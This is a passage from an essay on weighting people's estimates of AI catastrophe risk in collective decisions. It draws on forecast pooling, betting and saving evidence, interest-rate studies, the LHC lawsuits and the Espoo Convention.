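The geometric mean has an awkward flaw. Applied to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 50% for Ana and 99.9% for Ben, the same method gives about 71%. The two results should add up to 100% and don't. The usual remedy is to average the odds instead. The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so Ana's are 1 and Ben's are about 0.001. The geometric mean of the odds is

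√(1 × 0.001001) ≈ 0.0316

which corresponds to a probability of 0.0316 ÷ 1.0316, or about 3.1%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then comes out at 96.9%, as it should.

Each method is defensible. If an official thinks either Ana or Ben is right but has no idea which, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25%. The average also gives weight to every warning, whereas with the geometric mean of odds, one expert who says the risk is exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever anyone else thinks.

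The advantage of pooling odds with a geometric mean is that the result is the same whether officials pool the estimates before or after people respond to new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a safety test result is ten times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Each person's odds should then go up tenfold, and the geometric mean of the odds also goes up tenfold, to about 24% as a probability. With the ordinary average, the order changes the answer, which is hard to defend when the evidence is the same. If Ana and Ben update first, she goes to 91% and he goes to 1%, for an average of 46%. If officials pool first and then update their 25%, they get 77%.

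The tournament provides some support for pooling forecasts by the median, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast on the questions with known answers. But a median works well when people's errors are scattered around the truth, and no one could check whether this was true of the estimates for 2100. If a panel splits into two camps, its median depends mainly on which camp is larger.

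The effect of a panel's makeup also depends on how officials combine its estimates. Imagine a panel of 100 people, each of whom holds either the concerned group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12%, and suppose that proceeding is worthwhile only if the risk is below 2.5%, as for the original 100 voters. The ordinary average exceeds that threshold with 12 concerned members, the median with about half the panel, and the geometric mean of odds with 58. If the panel had between 12 and 57 concerned members, someone who knew their views in advance could get either answer through the choice of formula alone.

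The tournament's participants agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI this century well below 1%. A government could act on that agreement by funding safety research without deciding whose estimate is right, but it would still need a probability estimate to weight anyone's vote.

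## What bets, markets and saving reveal about stated probabilities

Contestants in a forecasting tournament have little reason to lie about the risk of extinction, but voters under the own-estimate rule have a strong one because a different figure could give them more influence. The rule therefore needs a way to find out what people really believe. Economists have devised several, but all of them have problems when applied to extinction.

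### Who gains from exaggerating

Each of the 100 voters would gain 1 year from proceeding and lose 40 in a catastrophe. Ana's honest estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe gives her a weight of 19, but she could raise it to almost 39 by claiming to be nearly certain of it. Ben could raise his weight only from 0.96 to 1 by lowering his stated estimate from 0.1% to zero.

The thirty voters who believe in a 5% risk are the most tempted to lie. Each has a weight of 1 and could raise it to 39 by claiming certainty. Two voters who did this would outweigh all sixty people who agree with Ben, by 78 to 57.6.

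Ben's side would have to exaggerate the benefits instead. If all forty opponents claimed certainty, their total weight would be 1,560, and each of the sixty people on Ben's side would need to claim a gain of just over 26 years to outweigh them. That claim would be easy to defend, since Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Officials might respond by capping stakes at 39 years. But if voters were dishonest and all claimed the maximum, own-estimate weighting would give every vote the same weight, and proceeding would win by 60 to 40, as it would in an ordinary vote.

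### Why ordinary rewards fail

The usual way to keep forecasters honest is to pay them according to what happens. Suppose Ana reports a probability of q, and officials fine her (1 − q)² thousand dollars if the event happens and q² thousand if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected fine is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by telling the truth.

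Nobody can collect a fine after extinction, so only the second term matters to her. That term is smallest when q is zero, whatever she believes. The fines would push everyone towards claiming there is no risk, while the voting weights would push people like Ana towards claiming catastrophe is certain. The two effects would cancel out at her real estimate only by luck.

Prediction markets have a similar problem. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price normally reflects how likely they think the event is. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless even to someone who expects to die. Another contract could pay $1 if humanity survives until 2050. But an ordinary government bond that pays $1 in 2050 is also worthless if everyone is dead by then, so Ana and Ben should each be willing to pay about as much for the contract as for the bond. Comparing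 the two prices therefore reveals nothing about the risk.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. When two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about scenarios in which money still has value.

### Loans that only survivors repay

Comparing a payment in 2050 with a payment today is more informative, because Ana doubts that she will be around for the later one. The economist Bryan Caplan used this idea in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns about AI. According to Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of that year. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, which they test by whether any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can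 use the money even if AI does end the world.

Caplan regards this as mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, will stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate his $100 would have doubled by 2030 anyway. That makes the bet a poor guide to anyone's beliefs about AI. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. He would have to repay either debt only if the world survived, so the bank loan is the better deal however likely he thinks extinction is.

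The same is true of Caplan. If Yudkowsky pays, the bet leaves Caplan richer than a savings account paying 3% would in every future where he is alive to collect, so even someone who shared Yudkowsky's fears would prefer Caplan's side of the bet to the account. Yudkowsky's side should appeal to a pessimist only if he has no savings to spend and no cheaper way to borrow, or if he wants something from the bet besides money.

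In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explained that he had asked to bet on the end of the world to exploit Caplan's luck, since he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the risk. Another reader thought the sum was too small to be a costly sign of sincerity.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports a second bet on the same terms. He has paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19%. Caplan also says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously.

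That is a fair challenge to someone who is certain of catastrophe, but a weaker one to Ana. Suppose she has $150,000 to spend over two periods of equal length, earns no interest, and gets half as much out of an extra dollar when she is already spending twice as much. If she were sure to survive, she would spend $75,000 in each period. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of dying between the two, she should spend $100,000 in the first and still save $50,000, a third of her money, because she may well need it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should spend about $77,000 in the first period, only about $2,000 more than if they were sure to survive, which is too small a difference to notice in their bank statements.

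Officials could turn such loans into a test. Anyone who claimed a probability of q would have to accept $100 now and repay $100 ÷ (1 − q) if the world survived, or $200 for a claim of 50% and $10,000 for a claim of 99%. This would discourage some exaggeration, but it would put a price on influence instead of measuring belief. A rich person could raise her weight from 19 to almost 39 for a sum she would hardly miss. A poor person who sincerely believed the risk was 99% might find that nobody trusted her to repay.

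### Scoring people against one another

Officials don't have to wait for 2030 if they pay people for predicting each other's forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring. But Ana could predict everyone else's forecasts perfectly and still claim 99%, because her own claim doesn't affect her score.

Officials could instead use each voter's prediction of the group's median as that voter's estimate. If people predicted well, all 100 voters would then have nearly the same number. That might be a sensible way to find a common estimate, but it would no longer be the own-estimate rule.

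In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that does reward people's own answers, which he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average (a geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. People earn further points if their predictions are accurate. Suppose the average prediction is that 20% of people will put the risk above 10%, and 40% do. Each of them earns log 2, because the answer was twice as common as expected. If the average prediction for lower answers was 80%, everyone else earns log 0.75, which is a loss.

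Under this system, people should expect to score best by answering honestly, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who enjoyed a film has more reason to think others will enjoy it than someone who disliked it. She should therefore expect enjoyment to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to score best by saying that she enjoyed it. By the same reasoning, Ana should expect high estimates of the risk to be more common than the group predicts, and Ben should expect the same of low estimates.

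But if everyone has read the latest survey of opinions about AI, the predictions will be about right. Every answer then earns roughly log 1, or zero, and Ana loses almost nothing by lying. Prelec's argument also assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. The long debates between concerned and sceptical forecasters suggest that much of the disagreement about AI comes from different views of how the world works.

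Even without these problems, people do best by answering honestly only if others are honest too. Suppose the thirty moderate voters secretly agree to claim certainty, and the average prediction is that 1% of the group will do so. Their answer is then at least 30 times as common as predicted, so they earn a large reward for lying as well as the extra votes.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

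People also reveal something about their beliefs through everyday choices, when they aren't trying to influence a vote. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save. The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect during the Cold War, another time when many people thought a catastrophe was likely.

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), Slemrod found that the threat had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, though he didn't regard his tests as conclusive. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) explains the method. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting saving, and tried several such measures. Such a study follows one country through a few decades, during which much besides the threat of war was changing.

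*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 OECD countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys of how likely people thought a world war was. With other known influences on saving held constant, a country's net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower if an extra 10% of its population thought war was likely.

That seems too large for fear alone to explain. If only the extra 10% changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Most people save far less than that, so they would have to run up large debts. Perhaps everybody is a little more afraid in a country where more people expect war, including those who call war unlikely. Or perhaps the countries differed in some other way that the study didn't measure.

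Evidence about individuals is more useful for checking a particular voter's claims. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. They found that people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and had less ambitious saving plans relative to what they currently saved, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

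So people's stated fears of catastrophe probably reflect what they believe, at least on average. But officials can't use an average tendency to work out whether Ana's real estimate is 50% or 20%. The people in these surveys also had nothing to gain from their answers. If a high estimate brought extra votes, many people with ordinary savings would claim one, and the connection between fear and saving would weaken.

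### What interest rates would do

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors' beliefs about AI should affect real interest rates. They consider AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save, because they expect to be far richer or dead. When many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the money that remains, so both expectations should push rates up.

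In the simplest version of the theory, the long-run real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, m is the annual probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and everyone expects growth of 30% a year, real interest rates should be above 30%.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin observes that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concludes that markets don't expect an economic explosion in the near future. An earlier post by Chow and colleagues allowed for the possibility that markets are badly wrong.

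The formula also gives the rise in real rates that a given level of worry would cause. If every investor agreed with Ana that the risk was 50%, and thought it was spread evenly over the next 30 years, m would be about 2.3%, and real rates would be 2.3 percentage points higher than if nobody was worried. Economists might notice a rise that large. If every investor thought the risk was 10%, like the median AI researcher, rates would be only about 0.35 points higher.

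A difference of that size would be very hard to detect. The natural rate of interest is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of it have risen by about 1 point in the United States since 2020. They tracked four such estimates in the three days around news about government deficits, AI and monetary policy. Deficit news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news and also drifted down around Federal Reserve meetings. If economists can't explain a rise of 1 point, they can hardly attribute 0.35 points to fear of extinction.

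There are also doubts about the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing", so its effect on saving is less clear than the formula suggests. The discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* suggests that AI might make extra money more valuable, for instance by letting people live much longer, which would give anyone who expects to live Bostrom's 1,400 years a good reason to save. One participant accepts this weakness in the argument but still thinks low rates are evidence that most investors don't expect such AI soon.

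Interest rates could also rise because people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, which has little to do with either growth or death. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case in which people who are wealthy when the AI arrives get control of more of the labour it automates. In the model, competition for that wealth pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

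Andrews and Farboodi tested how bond markets respond to AI news by looking at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To judge whether any movement was more than chance, they compared these dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

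They then divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, changed around each one. For 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and the fall in rates was concentrated in this group. For the other 13, the forecast moved later and rates hardly changed. Rates therefore fell when AI seemed to be advancing faster than expected, although the simple theory predicts a rise.

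Taken literally, the theory implies that each release made investors expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or a world so rich that saving is pointless. If the whole effect came from extreme outcomes, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the annual probability by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Since a probability can't fall below zero, their estimate in 2022 must have been at least 2.93% a year, which amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond traders were already more pessimistic or more utopian than Ana before most of them had used a chatbot.

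Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence against this reading. Ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity, and a change in the probability of extinction alone can't alter the ratio of their prices. They discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save most of what they gain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, that faster growth improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer, although Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default. They also cite *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that rates fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released models that anyone could download.

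Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, based on unusual movements in a market with no direct connection to AI. That inference is reasonable, but hope, fear or a change in who owns the wealth could each explain the same movements, so they can't confirm or refute anyone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Belief and stake

Saving is hard to use as a check on voters' claims because hope and fear can both reduce it. Ana spends $100,000 of her $150,000 in the first period because she may not live to see the second. Suppose Ben also has $150,000 and is almost sure to survive, but expects AI to bring him another $50,000 in the second period. He also spends $100,000 in the first period, so that he can spend the same amount in each. Both save $50,000, so an official could not tell from their accounts that Ana wants to stop the launch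 and Ben wants it to go ahead.

Giving up a lot for a belief can be good evidence of sincerity. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, he gave up far more than the $100 at issue between Caplan and Yudkowsky. But a person might resign over a 10% risk or a 70% risk, and those two figures would produce very different weights under the own-estimate rule.

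Market prices reflect people's wealth as well as their beliefs. An investor with $10 million in bonds affects interest rates far more than a teacher with an overdraft, although each might have 40 years of life to lose. An official who took a probability from the bond market would in effect be weighting people's beliefs by their money, which is close to how the old tax-based voting systems treated votes.

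Saving also reflects the total risk a person expects to face, not the part that one launch adds. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone soon, whatever this developer does, has the strongest reason to spend her savings but almost nothing at stake in the vote.

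## How courts and treaties decide whose risk estimate earns a hearing

Judges and treaty bodies have also had to deal with people who feared a catastrophe that officials thought impossible or very unlikely. They considered how much evidence a frightened person must produce before anyone else has to listen, and mostly didn't try to find out what anyone privately believed. The closest precedent for Ana's position is a group of lawsuits over a particle accelerator.

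### Suing to save the Earth

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from operating. Physicists use the collider, which lies beneath the border between France and Switzerland, to smash beams of protons together. It is run by CERN, an organisation of European states. The court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) lists three things the two men feared the collider might do: turn the whole Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; create a tiny black hole into which the Earth would fall; or create a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole) that would set off a runaway reaction.

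The US government replied with a safety review by CERN's own assessment group, which had found "no basis for any concerns" about anything the collider might produce.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics. Only one law could have given her authority over the dispute. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions", so she had to decide whether the collider was one. The United States had paid $531 million towards its construction, about 9% of the cost, and had a seat on CERN's council but no vote. In an earlier case, a federal share of 10% had not been enough to make a project a major federal action. Gillmor accepted that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but she quoted the Supreme Court's view that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

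Under this test, neither the size of the harm nor its probability matters much, because the American share of the cost would have been 9% even if every physicist had agreed with Wagner.

Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal for a different reason. It held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would help. The injury can be in the future, but there must be a "credible threat of harm", and the judges thought Wagner had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They added that he would have lost even if the threat had been credible, because CERN controlled the collider and wasn't a party to the case, so an order against the US government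 would have changed nothing.

American procedure has something like the own-estimate rule at the start of a case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit normally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, though not that every conclusion drawn from them is reasonable. But if the defendant disputes the facts that give the court its authority, the plaintiff has to produce evidence. At the hearing, Sancho and Wagner challenged the government's account of its role at CERN, but they offered no substantive written evidence.

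### How likely the harm has to be

The Ninth Circuit didn't say how probable a threat must be to count as credible, or whether a worse harm could make up for a lower probability. Ana would have a better chance than Ben of meeting the standard if judges accepted her figure, but the court didn't say whether they should. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

A more recent case shows that plaintiffs can lack standing even when the threat is widely accepted. In June 2026 the same appeals court rejected a lawsuit by 22 young people, described in ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), over three presidential orders that aimed to increase fossil fuel production. The plaintiffs argued that the orders violated their rights to life and liberty. According to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026), the judges found the alleged injuries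 too speculative to trace to the orders, and the requested remedy beyond a court's constitutional powers.

The difficulty there was showing what the orders themselves would do. Ana would face the same problem, because she would have to explain how much of her 50% risk comes from the developer she is suing.

The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) opposed the collider lawsuit in a brief for a group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel prize winners. The brief argued that the claim was speculative and that the plaintiffs had no "particularized injury". The government had made a similar argument in the lower court. The Ninth Circuit didn't rely on the lack of a particularized injury. Requiring one would further restrict who can sue, and would be hard to reconcile with the all-affected principle. If an injury has to set the plaintiff apart from other people, nobody could sue over a threat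 to the whole world, even though residents could sue over a threat to their town.

A reasonable defence of this restriction is that when a decision affects everyone about equally, equal votes are roughly proportional to stakes, so elected politicians can deal with it. But this works only if the voters' government has some control over the decision. Wagner could vote for members of Congress, but the United States had no vote at CERN.

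### When an apocalypse has to be practically impossible

German judges said much more about probability. The plaintiff, a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, thought that in the worst case the collider could destroy the planet in less than five years. Germany belongs to CERN, so she wanted the German government to press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the warnings empirically.

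The country's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take up her complaint, but it agreed with her on several points. It didn't make her wait for the ordinary courts to rule, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before then, and if she was right, the loss would be final. It also held that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to trigger that duty. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule them out.

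This sliding scale makes more sense for a whole population than for one person. Suppose the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Ana, who has 40 years left, would lose just over a second of expected life, which hardly seems worth a lawsuit. But if eight billion people each stood to lose 40 years, their expected loss would total 320 years, or eight people's remaining lives. A court that considered only the plaintiff's own stake would ignore almost all of that loss.

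Anyone can describe an enormous harm, and if its probability only has to be above zero, a large enough imaginary disaster will outweigh any real benefit. The Bundesverfassungsgericht therefore required a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, however large the disaster was. The plaintiff had to engage with the arguments against her theory at a suitable technical level, and couldn't simply challenge the government to refute it. Some of her reasoning relied on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that she said nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The judges feared that if they accepted such reasoning, people could block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

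The German woman who lost a court case over a particle collider didn't have to prove that it would destroy the Earth, although the title of a 2010 news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, suggests she did. The court would have required precautions against a possibility that scientists took seriously or couldn't entirely exclude.

Requiring a coherent mechanism also handles unreasonable estimates better than capping them at a fixed figure. It is hard to justify a cap of 10% over one of 9%, but easier to explain why a theory fails if its author can't say how one step leads to the next. However, this requirement only separates serious warnings from baseless ones. Someone with a coherent account of an AI catastrophe could put its probability at 1% or 60%, and the own-estimate rule would treat those two figures very differently.

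The government's assessment of the collider prevailed. The court held that officials must consider every tenable scientific view but needn't satisfy all of them, and that judges should review the assessment without replacing it with their own. Most of the scientists who had studied the question thought the disaster scenarios had been refuted, and the minority claimed only that they hadn't been. The court's approach is close to the expert-estimate rule, except that nobody had to produce a probability and the government decided how to weigh the experts.

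Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a German ruling that relied on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008. Outsiders could check the main arguments, which reduces the usual worry about an organisation supplying the evidence that its own experiment is safe. Cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing any harm, and some very dense stars couldn't exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

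Ana would have a stronger case than the woman from Zurich. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, so hers would not be an isolated warning. Even Ben's estimate might help her, since few people would say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is practically no chance. If judges applied the German standard literally, either estimate would be high enough to require the state to guard against the risk, even though the two differ by a factor of 500.

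She might still lose, because she would have to show that the government had taken no precautions or plainly inadequate ones. The court's strict standard is compatible with its deference to the government only when most experts agree. If they are evenly split, officials could follow the less worried half, and judges who refuse to settle scientific disputes would find it hard to object.

Hungary stopped work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube in 1989 because it feared serious damage to the river's water and wildlife. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that both sides submitted a large amount of scientific evidence to the International Court of Justice, which concluded in 1997 that it didn't need to decide whose was better. The judges considered the dangers mostly long-term and uncertain, so not "imminent" enough to excuse Hungary from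 the treaty it had signed. The court told the two countries to negotiate, and almost 25 years later they still hadn't agreed.

That requirement would be a serious obstacle for Ana. A 50% risk spread over the next 30 years is very large, but it might not be imminent until it was too late to act.

### The right to be consulted

The people who sued over the collider wanted to stop it or limit its energy. A country that fears a project across its border can make the more modest request to be consulted. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), usually known as the Espoo Convention, gives its members this right.

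The Convention covers 17 types of project, such as motorways, large dams and nuclear power stations. If one of these is likely to cause significant environmental harm in another member country, the government planning it must notify any country it thinks may be affected, no later than it informs its own public. That country can take part in the environmental assessment, and people in the areas at risk can comment on the same terms as the planning country's own public. The planning government makes the final decision, but it must take due account of what they say and give its reasons.

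The government that wants the project makes the first estimate of the risk to everyone else. Under the same system, if Ben were the developer, his estimate would determine whether Ana heard about the launch.

A country that thinks a government has wrongly left it out can demand information and talks. If the two still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each country appoints one, and those two choose a president. The president can't be a citizen or resident of either country, work for either, or have dealt with the matter before. If the two experts haven't agreed on a president after two months, either country can ask the head of UNECE to choose. The commission decides by majority and includes any dissent in its opinion, which is only advisory.

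This is a clever way to settle a question between two sides that distrust each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each appointed an expert who shared their view, and the president put the risk at 5%. If the commission had to decide whether the risk was above 2.5%, Ana's expert would say yes, Ben's would say no, and the president would settle it with a yes. The majority always agrees with the middle estimate, so Ana would gain nothing by appointing someone who put the risk at 99% instead of 50%. If officials averaged the three estimates, appointing the 99% expert would raise the result from about 18% to about 35%.

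The commission therefore resembles the neutral-estimate rule, although its neutrality comes from how the countries choose its members rather than from a particular number. Much depends on the president, so if the two experts couldn't agree on one, the head of UNECE would in effect choose the estimate.

The commission also doesn't measure a country's whole stake, because it considers only harm. A country that would gain from a neighbor's project has no right to take part under the Convention. If the same rule applied to AI launches, people abroad who feared a catastrophe could comment, but patients abroad who needed the new medicines could not.

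### A canal in the Danube Delta

The first inquiry commission dealt with the Bystroe Canal, which Ukraine wanted to reopen as its own shipping route between the Danube and the Black Sea. Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but left out information the Convention required, and it didn't complete an environmental assessment until after work started. Romania asked for an inquiry. According to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, Ukraine argued that the Convention didn't apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory.

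In 2006 the commission unanimously found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The member appointed by Ukraine therefore agreed with the one appointed by Romania, whereas the concerned and sceptical forecasters still disagreed after months of debate about AI. The commission's question was easier because scientists can measure the physical effects of dredging, and because the commission needed only to decide whether harm was likely, not to agree on a probability.

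The finding did little to stop work on the canal. The ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), from the commission that protects the Danube, reports that a dredger was back at work on 4 November that year. Ukraine approved the second phase in December 2007. In 2008 the Convention's member countries declared that Ukraine had broken its obligations and issued a formal caution, but full-scale work on the second phase began in 2010. The caution was still in force in 2021.

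*International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* credits the long dispute with one real success, getting Ukraine to rewrite its environmental assessment laws to let the public take part. But none of the international proceedings stopped Ukraine from completing the canal. Romania had won the right to be heard, though the Convention did not require its views to carry any particular weight.

### A severe but unlikely accident

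The Bystroe commission had to assess harm from the ordinary operation of a canal. Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, is a much closer parallel to AI because it would probably harm other countries only if something went badly wrong.

Britain didn't notify its neighbours before approving the plant. Energy Voice reports that the committee that monitors compliance with the Espoo Convention found a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", because an accident, however unlikely, might affect countries such as Ireland, 150 miles away. But the British government wrote in December 2016 that the plant was not likely to have a significant adverse impact on another country, so it had no duty to consult its neighbours, according to a statement to an Irish parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2018). It still asked whether Ireland would find notification useful.

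In the report *Hinkley Point C*, by contrast, experts for Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, modelled a severe accident and concluded that they couldn't rule out an impact on central Europe, including Austria. They recommended that Britain's assessment include a worst-case release of radioactive material.

The British government and Austria's experts could have agreed about every physical fact and still disagreed about the risk, because the government was asking about the overall probability of harm and the experts were asking what an accident could do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a severe accident is one in 100,000 a year. Over 60 years, that is about 0.06%, a little less than Ben's estimate for AI. It would be odd to say that such a plant is likely to contaminate Austria, but contamination might be quite likely if an accident did happen.

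The committee took the wider view, which corresponds to Goodin's "possibly" rather than his "probably". It recommended that Britain hold discussions with countries that "cannot exclude" a significant impact, according to the commercial website SimplySwitch. A committee under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public participation, similarly concluded that authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", as quoted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

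Such a low threshold is easier to defend for a hearing than for a vote. Letting Austrians comment on Hinkley Point doesn't make British residents' comments count for less, but under the own-estimate rule, any weight Ana gains comes at Ben's expense. Someone could therefore think that every country that can't rule out harm should be heard, and still think that its fears shouldn't determine how much influence it has.

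Hearings can delay a project, though, and even a short delay to a large one can be expensive. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that the UN body asked Britain to consider refraining from further work at the site. Many countries may be unable to rule out some harm from a nuclear accident.

The committee's view also wasn't binding by itself. The UK government (2017) wrote in July that the Convention's member countries, meeting in Minsk, had not endorsed the recommendations on Hinkley Point. It still offered to share updated environmental information with its neighbours. Each member country has one vote at these meetings, whatever its size or distance from a reactor, so countries' influence over whether a worried neighbour should get a hearing isn't proportional to their stakes either.

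### What the Convention would cover in AI

Ana's country couldn't use the Espoo Convention to demand a say over an AI launch abroad, even if both countries had joined it, because training or releasing an AI system isn't on the convention's list of projects. The list does include power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts, which could cover a plant built to supply a large data centre. Neighbouring countries could then comment on the plant's smoke and cooling water.

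Two countries can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. The larger obstacle is the definition of a cross-border impact, which excludes any impact "exclusively of a global nature". A pollutant that drifts into Romania counts, but a catastrophe that killed everyone might not, because it would affect Romania no more than anywhere else. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since without it every coal plant could require consultation with every member country about the climate. Its effect is much like that of the particularized injury requirement in American courts, as both can exclude a harm because too many people would suffer it.

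### Who supplies the estimates for frontier AI

The most advanced AI systems have no equivalent of an Espoo notification. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess their own models and publish the results, much as CERN reviewed the safety of its own collider. Outside physicists overwhelmingly agreed with CERN, but independent AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by factors of a hundred or more.

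Independent evaluators such as METR provide a partial check, but their tests mostly measure capabilities, such as the length of the software tasks a model can complete. This is useful evidence about danger, but calculating a stake also requires estimating how likely the model is to use its abilities harmfully and how well people would respond. The forecasting surveys that do provide probabilities come from researchers who have no role in launch decisions.

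In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence for governments. Its members serve as individual experts and summarise research without prescribing policy. If the panel ever published a probability of catastrophe, officials could use it as a common estimate, with a better claim to neutrality than a figure from any company or single country. But it would still be an expert estimate, and members who disagreed with it would have as good a claim to expertise as the rest.

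All of these sources fit the expert-estimate rule better than they fit the other two rules, but only loosely. They inform decisions without setting anybody's voting weight, and they generally don't give the people at risk a right to comment and receive a reasoned reply. Ana can read a developer's report and complain about it in public, but the developer can ignore her, so she has less of a right to be heard than the Austrians had.

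### Consensus and consent

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, would give the public a much larger role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

The first condition relies on experts and the second on something like an equal vote, so together they give the experts and the public each a veto. The sixty of the 100 voters who want to proceed would have to wait for the scientists to agree. Even if every scientist came to share Ben's estimate of 0.1%, the forty who want to hold back might be enough to show that public support wasn't strong.

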